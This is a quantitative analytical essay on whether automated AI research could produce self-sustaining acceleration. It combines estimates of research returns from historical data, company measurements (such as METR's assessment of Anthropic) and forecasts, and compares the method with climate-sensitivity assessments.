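The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose managers expect 20% more progress from doubling the researchers and 60% more from doubling both. In the Cobb–Douglas case, these answers give 2^(wλ) = 1.2 and 2^λ = 1.6, so labour's share, w, is ln(1.2)/ln(1.6), or about 39%. Doubling compute alone should then bring 33% more progress (1.6/1.2). If managers expect less, they think labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the Cobb–Douglas formula assumes, and if they expect more, they think substitution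 is easier.

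## What do measurements at AI companies and expert forecasts add?

Nearly all historical estimates of r cover years when people did the research. AI systems now do a growing part of it, so researchers can look for the feedback loop while it is still forming. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips.

### Three links in the loop

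Better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to research effort, and the extra effort improves the software again. The strength of the loop is the product of three responses, and acceleration sustains itself if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software quality) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it in the loop rises by 1%. This condition also applies before full automation, unlike the threshold of r = 1. While people do almost all the research, the middle term is close to zero and the loop is weak, however high r is.

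Cunningham and colleagues suggest calculating the middle term as the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, which measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more copies. This assumes that companies divide their budgets well. Older research on the trade-off between training and running AI systems puts γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Multiplying γ by their value for the third term, 6.5, gives about 1 to 2. This is the m of the earlier conversion, the number of doublings of the AI workforce that one doubling of training efficiency is worth. At full automation, AI does all the labour, so the strength of the loop becomes r × w × m, which is the earlier target quantity without the adjustment for a much larger workforce.

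No company publishes what it spends on running AI researchers, so this method cannot yet give a current figure. Cunningham and colleagues instead worked out how large the middle term would have to be.

### The 15% threshold

They set r to 1, their own historical estimate. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A regression across models gives the value of 6.5, so doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points to the score (6.5 × ln 2).

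The calculation assumes that better software and more training compute raise the score in the same way. If many algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, 6.5 is too high for software alone. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is probably small, because he expects AI companies to remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months.

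With these values, the loop reaches a strength of 1 if each point on the index adds 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that strength, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To see how large the effect has been, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time had not established that AI sped up engineering at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported a fourfold speed-up. The two models are 16 points apart, so

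ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% a point, and the strength of the loop is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or nearly 0.6. In other words, a doubling of software quality adds 4.5 points, which raise research effort by about 48%. With r at 1, that effort eventually improves software by another 48%, less than the doubling that started the process.

The table shows the same calculation with other speed-ups.

| Increase in research effort over 16 points | Increase per point | Strength of the loop |
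|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.14 |
| 1.6× | 3% | 0.19 |
| 2× | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 |
| 11.7× | 15% | 1.00 |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and such impressions can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. That trial tested early-2025 tools, so it is better evidence that impressions are unreliable than of what AI can do now. Technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

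The survey also asked about labour, which is only one part of research effort. If labour's share is one third and labour and compute combine in the simplest (Cobb–Douglas) way, quadrupling labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold. The strength of the loop then falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the response has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 12 points doubled research effort and the last 4 doubled it again, the total would still be fourfold, but each of the last 4 points would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. The survey gives only the total, so it doesn't rule this out.

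The calculation assumes a value for r, so none of this is new evidence about r. Changing that value from 1 to 2, which follows from the fastest estimate of software progress, would double every figure in the last column and put the fourfold case above the threshold. The calibration does help convert r to the target, because it shows how much research effort a gain in capability adds.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

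A better estimate of r would need recent data on software quality, which companies rarely release. The closest thing to such data is a record that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text.

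*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token in a test text, then average the results, so a lower loss means better predictions. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.8 correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 45% for the correct token.

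*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This bears on r only indirectly. To turn loss into software quality, researchers have to work out how much training compute an older method would have needed to reach the same loss, then divide by the compute OpenAI used. As Raschka points out, the chart does not show training compute. Even with that figure, they would know only how much software quality grew, and calculating r also requires the growth of research input over the same period.

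The sudden change in slope also has a mundane explanation. The commentator gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, which let it apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the change as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the recent slope overstates the current pace of software progress, and the earlier slope leaves out progress that researchers had already made. The total fall averages roughly 0.05 a year over all four years.

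There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small, that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. OpenAI made that change with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could have distorted the slow early trend but is unlikely to have caused a break in 2026.

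Loss also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Loss can also change without a matching change in capability scores. METR researchers noted in December that when OpenAI's loss broke trend, its scores on two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As an explanation, they suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

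### How much of the work AI does

Companies publish more about how much of their research AI systems carry out. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues cite the figures below.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research and development work that AI did with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 |
| Anthropic | AI's share of approved code | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 |
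| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | About 8-fold, 2024 to spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often AI chose a better next research step than people did | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent running coding AI | 100-fold in about six months, to July 2026 |

All of these measure the degree of automation. They help to forecast when AI systems will be able to do every research task, but a company could reach 100% on each row whether r is 0.5 or 2.

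Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Even a rising success rate on the tasks researchers hand to agents in their daily work would be hard to interpret. The rate would understate the improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

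Anthropic's 26% figure relies on ratings by its own models. If it is accurate, and people still did as much research as before, Claude's part increased the total by about 35% (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35), so any larger speed-up must have come from AI helping people with the remaining 74%. The amount of code is an even less reliable measure of the speed-up, because engineers now write code they would have skipped when it took longer. Thomas Kwa nevertheless argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers.

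These figures could help estimate the loop's middle term if companies reported them alongside capability scores and research output. Spending data are also needed, because OpenAI's 100-fold increase would have added little to research effort if it was from 0.01% to 1% of research compute, but a great deal if it was from 0.3% to 30%.

### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

The most thorough study of whether AI has sped up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

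METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

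Anthropic had reached a similar estimate. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute growth doesn't change, the pace of software progress has to more than double to double the pace of capability gains. Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its long-run trend, and that software quality had been tripling each year. Effective compute then grew 13.5-fold a year. Doubling that pace means growth of 13.5², or about 180-fold, a year. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold, software has to improve about 40-fold a year. If the pace rises by METR's lower figure of 1.4 times instead,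 software has to improve only about 8-fold. Any estimate of r based on this speed-up therefore depends heavily on which models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that one such cause, the training method behind reasoning models, could explain most of the acceleration. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to be responsible. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount about a year later. On this view, Anthropic adopted the same training method later, and OpenAI saw no further acceleration.

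Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. Progress on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, did not speed up. The timing at the two companies makes nostalgebraist's explanation plausible for the start of Anthropic's speed-up, but it does not show how much AI labour has contributed since then.

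### Why faster progress does not reveal r

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which the speed-up alone does not determine.

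Suppose software quality used to triple every year and now improves ninefold every year. If research input still triples each year, the simple ratio of growth rates gives an r of 2. If input also grows ninefold, because the company has added experimental compute and AI labour, r is 1. If it grows 27-fold, r is about 0.67. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but AI labour clearly grew, and nobody has published a measure of how much.

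A second difficulty is that progress is not steady when effort has just jumped. In the research model, a sudden increase in effort speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ. If effort quadruples and the pace doubles, λ is 0.5. But r is λ/β, and the speed-up gives no information about β because ideas have not had time to get harder to find. With a β of 0.4, r is 1.25, and with a β of 0.8, it is 0.63. If effort stays constant after the jump, the growth rate falls by 24% over the next doubling of software quality in the first case and by 43% in the second. AI companies are unlikely to hold their research effort constant for long enough to measure this difference.

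We can still learn from the speed-up if we make assumptions about its cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: capability adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort raises capability. He concludes that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of capability gains at the old pace brought a large increase in labour. He raises his estimate of the second stage only slightly, because a doubling of the pace is evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks but not against a bottleneck that would cap progress at several times today's pace.

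His conclusion about the third stage, which includes r, depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. If AI labour was not responsible, then unless hiring or experimental compute also grew faster, each unit of effort must now bring more progress. Doubting AI's contribution is therefore a reason to raise one's estimate of r, at least for the period of the speed-up. If nostalgebraist is right, though, the higher returns came from one unusually productive method and may not last.

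Davidson calls the result a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion and says it could still go either way. In a combined estimate, this evidence is best treated as a joint likelihood for r and the growth of AI labour. High returns with modest labour growth predict much the same speed-up as low returns with rapid labour growth, so the data constrain the combination of the two much more than they constrain r alone.

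### Expert forecasts

In a 2025 METR pilot study, *Forecasting the impacts of AI R&D acceleration*, Cunningham and colleagues asked forecasters about a related event, a tripling by 2029 of the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute and software quality. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

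These probabilities differ from the probability that r exceeds 1. The growth rate could triple through a large one-time gain from automation even if r were below 1, and it could fail to triple by 2029 if r were high but automation came late. Even if we ignore the first possibility, a forecast of 20% could reflect an 80% chance of automation in time and a 25% chance that acceleration follows, or a 25% chance of automation in time and an 80% chance that acceleration follows. Similarly, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast covers automation but not whether each successor would arrive faster than the last.

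Even a direct forecast of r would not be a separate line of evidence, because forecasters base their views on the historical estimates, the debate about compute and the figures that companies publish. Once a researcher has included that evidence, the forecast adds almost nothing, and multiplying it in as another likelihood would count the same data twice. Agreement between forecasters is not independent confirmation either, because many of them have read the same few papers.

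Forecasts can still serve as a check on the calculation's result, or as a prior if the calculation leaves out the evidence they were based on. They would add new information only if forecasters knew something that wasn't in the other lines of evidence, such as unpublished results from inside a company. The METR study predates nearly all the measurements in this section, so its probabilities cannot account for the speed-up at Anthropic or the break in OpenAI's loss.

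## What do the AI estimates give when they are combined?

No published work appears to have combined the separate lines of evidence on r in one calculation, the way climate scientists did for climate sensitivity. Chan and colleagues consider each obstacle to acceleration separately and judge in words whether automated research could overcome it. Cunningham and colleagues use single values for two of the three links in their feedback loop and solve for the third, without calculating a range. Davidson and Houlden adjust a single estimate step by step, then choose the width of their range by judgement.

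AI forecasting more broadly has the same gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the field's influential models lack independent validation. They recommend testing those models as critically as climate scientists test theirs. They also argue that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models give a stronger signal because these independent methods have all moved towards earlier dates. That argument requires methods with separate sources of error, which most estimates of r do not have.

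### The closest attempt

Tadepalli comes nearest to a formal combination. He starts with four measurements of how fast AI software becomes more efficient, expressed as continuous yearly rates:

| Measurement | Yearly rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Computing power needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
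| Computing power needed to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92. Dividing it by the growth rate of company staff, 0.86, gives his central estimate of 1.07.

Tadepalli averages the four measurements instead of multiplying their likelihoods. Multiplying the likelihoods, as if the measurements were independent and of one rate, would give 0.43, with a 90% range of about 0.32 to 0.57 that excludes all four measurements. The lowest measurement would dominate the result because its source gives no error, and Tadepalli assigns it the fairly small error of another study. Averaging avoids this false precision, but the pooled rate has about the same relative uncertainty as a typical single source, and a fifth source with the same answer would not reduce it.

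Tadepalli then drew random values for six inputs, including the efficiency rate, and counted how often progress kept accelerating. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do both improve fast enough. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.

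He drew the six inputs independently on the grounds that they come from unrelated data. However, if software progress is faster than researchers think, two of the inputs would both be higher: the rate of efficiency progress and the share of AI's growing abilities that comes from better software instead of more computing power. Allowing for this link would make the two conditions hold together more often, but in at most 56% of draws, because the efficiency condition fails in the rest.

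Learning the true efficiency rate would remove 45% of the variance in whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for learning the other five inputs together. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

The growth of research input would matter more if Tadepalli had used a wider range for it. He considered continuous rates from 0.64 to 1.15, but also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, a continuous rate of 0.21. Dividing 0.92 by 0.21 gives returns of about 4.4. Using Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate for staff and computing power instead gives 0.8. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the measurements of running costs run from April 2024 to November 2025.

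### Which estimates share ingredients?

The table shows where nine published estimates overlap. The "threefold gain" is the yearly improvement in the training efficiency of language models, and the capability index is Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | Central value | Threefold gain | Company staff and compute data | Capability index | Research model | Years of rapid compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
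| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | Probably | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.39 | Partly | No | For the pace only | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
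| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | For the feedback loop only | Yes | Yes |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | Partly | Yes | As a check only | Yes | Yes |
| Erdil and colleagues, Stockfish | 0.83 | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The nine estimates use only six measurements of software progress: Tadepalli's four, plus one for reinforcement learning and one for chess. Four of the estimates draw on the finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubles every nine months. Ho and Whitfill use it directly, Chan and colleagues take it from Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate based on it, and Tadepalli gives it a sixth of the weight.

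The three estimates also use overlapping staff data. Tadepalli's growth rate of 0.86 is the average of the OpenAI figure that Ho and Whitfill use and a figure from Epoch AI, whose data Cunningham and colleagues also use. If the staff counts include many employees who do no research, or omit outside researchers, the error affects all three estimates.

Every estimate also relies on some version of the same research model, so comparing the estimates will not show whether the returns fall as software improves or change when the workforce suddenly grows a thousandfold.

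All the estimates except the one for chess come from years when training compute grew quickly. As Chan and colleagues note, this probably biases them upwards, while leaving out improvements made after initial training biases most of them downwards. The two errors may partly cancel, but nobody has measured by how much. Averaging more estimates with the same two errors would not remove either.

The Stockfish estimate is the most independent of the nine and also the lowest. Because it concerns a chess program, it avoids the shared errors but is less relevant to AI research.

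### One figure, two estimates

Replacing a single shared figure shows how misleading agreement can be. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's inputs and the one by Cunningham and colleagues both divide the growth rate of software quality by that of research input. With a threefold yearly gain in software quality, they are

ln(3)/1.15 ≈ 0.96

and

ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.0

They look like two teams confirming that r is close to 1. But one of the estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold yearly gain. With that figure, the results become

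ln(10)/1.15 ≈ 2.0

and

ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1

Both estimates roughly double and still agree to within about 5%. Their agreement shows that the two teams assumed similar growth in research input, but it provides no evidence about the software progress figure that both teams used.

### A worked combination

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. It treats Ho and Whitfill's 90% ranges for three fields of AI as independent measurements of the same r. Chan and colleagues give these ranges to three decimal places.

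The ranges are lopsided, with more room above the centre than below it. A lognormal distribution, in which ln r follows a bell curve, has this shape. The centre of the bell curve is the average of the logarithms of the two limits. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side, so the standard deviation, σ, is the distance between those logarithms divided by 3.29. For computer vision, the limits are 0.727 and 2.094:

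centre = (ln 0.727 + ln 2.094)/2 = (−0.319 + 0.739)/2 = 0.210

σ = (0.739 + 0.319)/3.29 = 0.322

Multiplying bell curves gives another bell curve, in which each estimate has a weight of 1/σ².

| Field | 90% range for r | Centre of ln r | σ | 1/σ² | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 | 0.210 | 0.322 | 9.7 | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380–2.708 | 0.014 | 0.597 | 2.8 | 13% |
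| Language models | 1.069–3.212 | 0.617 | 0.334 | 8.9 | 42% |
| **Combined** | **1.0–2.0** | **0.354** | **0.216** | **21.4** | **100%** |

The combined centre is the weighted average of the three centres, 0.354, and the combined σ is 1/√21.4, or 0.216. The median of r is e^0.354, or 1.43. The threshold r = 1 (ln r = 0) is 0.354/0.216 = 1.64 standard deviations below the centre, so the probability that r exceeds 1 is 95%.

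Two approximations make little difference. First, the lognormal curve for reinforcement learning has a median of 1.01, while the published median is about 1.2. Centring all three curves on their published medians raises the combined median to about 1.5 and the probability to 97%. Second, the ranges are posteriors, so multiplying them counts the original prior three times. If Ho and Whitfill used the same very broad prior as Erdil and colleagues, removing the two extra copies changes the median by 0.01.

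#### Adding a shared error

The 95% result assumes that errors in the three fields are unrelated. But for all three, Ho and Whitfill used published papers to measure research input and assumed steady progress. Their ranges cover uncertainty within the research model but not mistakes in these choices.

Suppose a shared error multiplies all three estimates by the same unknown factor, with a 90% chance that the factor is between one half and two. Its standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln(2)/1.645, or 0.421. Combining the fields does nothing to reduce it, so it adds to the earlier error as squares:

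√(0.216² + 0.421²) = 0.474

The median stays at 1.43, but the 90% range widens to 0.65–3.1. The threshold of r = 1 is now only 0.354/0.474 = 0.75 standard deviations below the centre, so the probability that r exceeds 1 falls to 77%.

A factor of two is not extreme. Replacing threefold software progress with tenfold changes r by slightly more than that, and defining computer vision research so that the number of contributors doubled every 26 months instead of every 13 would change it by about as much. The shared error implies a correlation of about 0.6 between the computer vision and language model estimates, compared with the 0.18 that the climate scientists' test implied for their process and historical evidence.

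#### Adding the limit on computing power

So far the calculation concerns r, while the fate of automated research depends on the returns when computing power for experiments stays constant. In the Cobb–Douglas case, with labour's share at one third, these are a third of r. Dividing by three subtracts ln(3), or 1.099, from the centre:

0.354 − 1.099 = −0.744

The median falls to 0.48 and the 90% range to 0.22–1.04. The threshold of 1 is now 0.744/0.474 = 1.57 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability that the returns exceed it is about 6%.

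The next table repeats the calculation with smaller and larger shared errors.

| Shared error (90% range) | 90% range for r | Probability that r exceeds 1 | Probability after the compute discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0–2.0 | 95% | 0.03% |
| Factor of 1.5 either way | 0.83–2.4 | 86% | 1% |
| Factor of 2 either way | 0.65–3.1 | 77% | 6% |
| Factor of 3 either way | 0.45–4.5 | 69% | 14% |

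Without the discount, the probability that r exceeds 1 falls by 26 percentage points as the shared error rises from nothing to a factor of three either way. The discount, which divides by three, lowers the probability by at least 55 points in every row of the table. If there is no shared error, two researchers could use the same three ranges and disagree only about whether to apply the discount, and one would be 95% sure of acceleration while the other would be more than 99.9% sure of the opposite.

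Chan and colleagues leave Ho and Whitfill's values undivided, which corresponds to 77%, but Ho and Whitfill divide them by three in their technical appendix, which corresponds to 6%.

Davidson and Houlden multiplied their estimate by 0.75 to allow for limited experimental compute, and with that factor the probability of acceleration is 56%. It falls to 24% if labour's share is 50%, and to about 1% if the share is 25%. The probability exceeds 50% only if labour's share is above 70% (1/1.43).

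### Changing the discount and the prior

A researcher who is unsure whether the discount applies can average the two results. With equal weight on each, the probability of acceleration is (77% + 6%)/2, or about 42%. It rises to 50% if the weight on the full discount falls to 38%.

More data of the same kind would not help choose that weight, because both interpretations fit the same growth in papers and software quality equally well. They differ only about what would happen if computing power stopped growing, and it kept growing throughout the years in the data.

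The calculation also needs a prior for r, and the results above treat all values of ln r as equally likely. Spreading the prior evenly over r favours high values and raises the 77% to 89%. One could just as well spread it evenly over 1/r, the number of times research effort must double for each doubling of software quality, and the result would then fall to 61%. Climate scientists faced the same choice between a prior for climate sensitivity and one for the feedbacks.

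Evidence from other technologies could also supply the prior. The next table compares two such priors with the original one. One is centred on 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, and the other on 4, the value Forethought calculated for algorithms of all kinds. Each has a 90% range from a quarter of its central value to four times that value. All the results include the twofold shared error.

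| Weight on the compute discount | Prior centred on 0.32 | All values of ln r equally likely | Prior centred on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 77% | 93% |
| 25% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| 50% | 25% | 42% | 52% |
| 75% | 13% | 24% | 32% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 6% | 11% |

The choice of prior affects the probability a good deal, but less than the choice of model does. The priors in the two outer columns differ by more than a factor of 12, but without the discount the resulting probabilities differ by only 43 percentage points. Applying the full discount changes the probability within each column by 50 to 82 points.

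### Other corrections

Converting r into the returns that determine acceleration requires other adjustments besides the discount. Davidson and Houlden allow for the greater capability of more efficiently trained systems, improvements after initial training, and gains that depend on ever larger hardware. Applying their factors to the combined estimate, one after another, gives the following results.

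| Cumulative correction | Factor | Median | Probability of exceeding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined r with shared error | – | 1.43 | 77% |
| Computing power for experiments stays constant | × 1/3 | 0.48 | 6% |
| Training efficiency also makes systems more capable | × 2 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Developers also improve systems after initial training | × 1.45 | 1.38 | 75% |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware | × 9/16 | 0.78 | 30% |

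The 6% includes the best-known downward correction and none of the upward ones, so it is no more final than the 77%. Someone could stop after any row and report a probability that looked reasonable, because each correction has some evidence behind it and none is well measured.

The corrections are also uncertain. If their product could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the last probability rises from 30% to 34%. Including or leaving out a single correction has a larger effect, changing the probability by 29 to 71 percentage points.

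Leaving out the data from one area of AI has a moderate effect. The 77% in the first row falls to 63% without language models, and rises to 82% without computer vision and 80% without reinforcement learning. As in the climate assessment, removing one source of evidence changes the result less than reconsidering how all the sources relate to the target.

### Do the three fields share one r?

Multiplying the ranges assumes that computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all have the same true r, and there is no strong reason to expect this. The estimates by Erdil and colleagues for older software range from 0.83 for chess to 3.54 for SAT solvers, which suggests that r varies between kinds of software. Progress in reinforcement learning is also measured in data, while progress in the other two AI fields is measured in computing power.

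A standard test finds no conflict between the three ranges. If r were the same in all three fields, estimates with these errors would differ by this much or more in over half of cases. But with only three wide ranges, the test would probably miss even a large difference between fields.

Automated AI research would in effect be a fourth field, whose r might differ from that of the other three. Suppose that each field's r is within a factor of two of their common centre, again as a 90% range. Even without shared error, the probability that r exceeds 1 in a new field is then 73%, rather than 95%. With shared error, it is 68%. Adding more fields would improve the estimate of the average r but would not show how far the new field's r is from that average.

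One could instead use only the language-model range, since today's leading AI systems developed from language models. The median is then 1.85. With the twofold shared error, the probability is 87% before the compute discount and 19% after it. This avoids averaging different fields, but the result depends entirely on one growth rate and one choice of which papers to count.

The chess data show how fragile the assumption of a single r is. The Stockfish estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Multiplying it in as a fourth independent measurement lowers the combined median from 1.43 to 1.04, and the probability that r exceeds 1 from 95% to 60%. Because of its small standard error, chess would have more weight than all three AI fields together. Leaving chess out requires arguing that chess programs differ from AI systems in ways that matter for r, and the same argument could apply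 to image classifiers.

Training and running efficiency may not belong in one average either. Tadepalli pools measurements of both, but Cunningham and colleagues also model them as separate kinds of research that help each other. More capable systems find ways to reduce running costs, and lower running costs let more AI researchers work on training. In their model, this feedback between the two adds to the feedback within each. Suppose, for example, that a 1% improvement in either kind of efficiency speeds up further gains of the same kind by 0.7% and gains of the other kind by 0.4%. Neither kind could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 1, but together they could, because 0.7 plus 0.4 is 1.1. Averaging the two same-kind effects would give 0.7 and miss the acceleration.

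## Where does the comparison with climate science break down?

Climate scientists combined their evidence and got a narrower range. Applied to three fields of AI research, with an allowance for shared error, the same method gave a 77% chance of acceleration without the discount for limited computing power and 6% with it. More research could remove some of this contrast, because few people have studied the returns to AI research, and only for a few years. The rest comes from differences between the two subjects.

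### An energy budget and a growth model

The equation behind climate sensitivity starts from the conservation of energy. If Earth absorbs more energy than it sends to space, the surplus must be stored somewhere, and scientists can look for it in the oceans. Even without a climate record, physics predicts that a warmer planet radiates more energy, and this response alone would put climate sensitivity at 1.3 °C. The research model has no conserved quantity, and it lacks a similar starting point because no theory predicts λ or β.

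Chan and colleagues point out that economists have validated such models only at growth rates of a few percent a year. After full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a developer's research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

Researchers have applied the model to growth much faster than a few percent a year. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, and the efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled every year. But most of the software estimates, apart from the one for chess, use one average growth rate for output and one for input. Some value of r will fit any such pair exactly, so the fit does not test the model.

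Conservation of energy alone does not determine climate sensitivity, because it is compatible with any value of the feedback parameter Λ. To estimate sensitivity from the energy budget, scientists also assume that Earth's response is proportional to its average surface temperature. This is an approximation, and *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* had to correct for cases where it fails. The assessment also found that the choice of model for interpreting the evidence added considerable uncertainty beyond the errors reported in individual studies. Detailed physical models of the climate have not converged either. Their range of sensitivities widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in one generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the next.

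Climate scientists can calculate many of their corrections with physical models of the atmosphere. Nobody can simulate a research laboratory this way, so the corrections for r come from company budgets, other industries, small experiments and judgement.

### No ice age for automated research

The last ice age was about as large a disturbance as the one that defines climate sensitivity. Its forcing was about −8.4 W/m², and quadrupling carbon dioxide causes a forcing of about 8 W/m². Climate scientists therefore have to correct the ice-age evidence for differences in conditions, but they do not have to extrapolate to a much larger change. AI researchers have to extrapolate because no research field has yet run without people, and the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported is far smaller than the thousandfold growth in the workforce that might occur.

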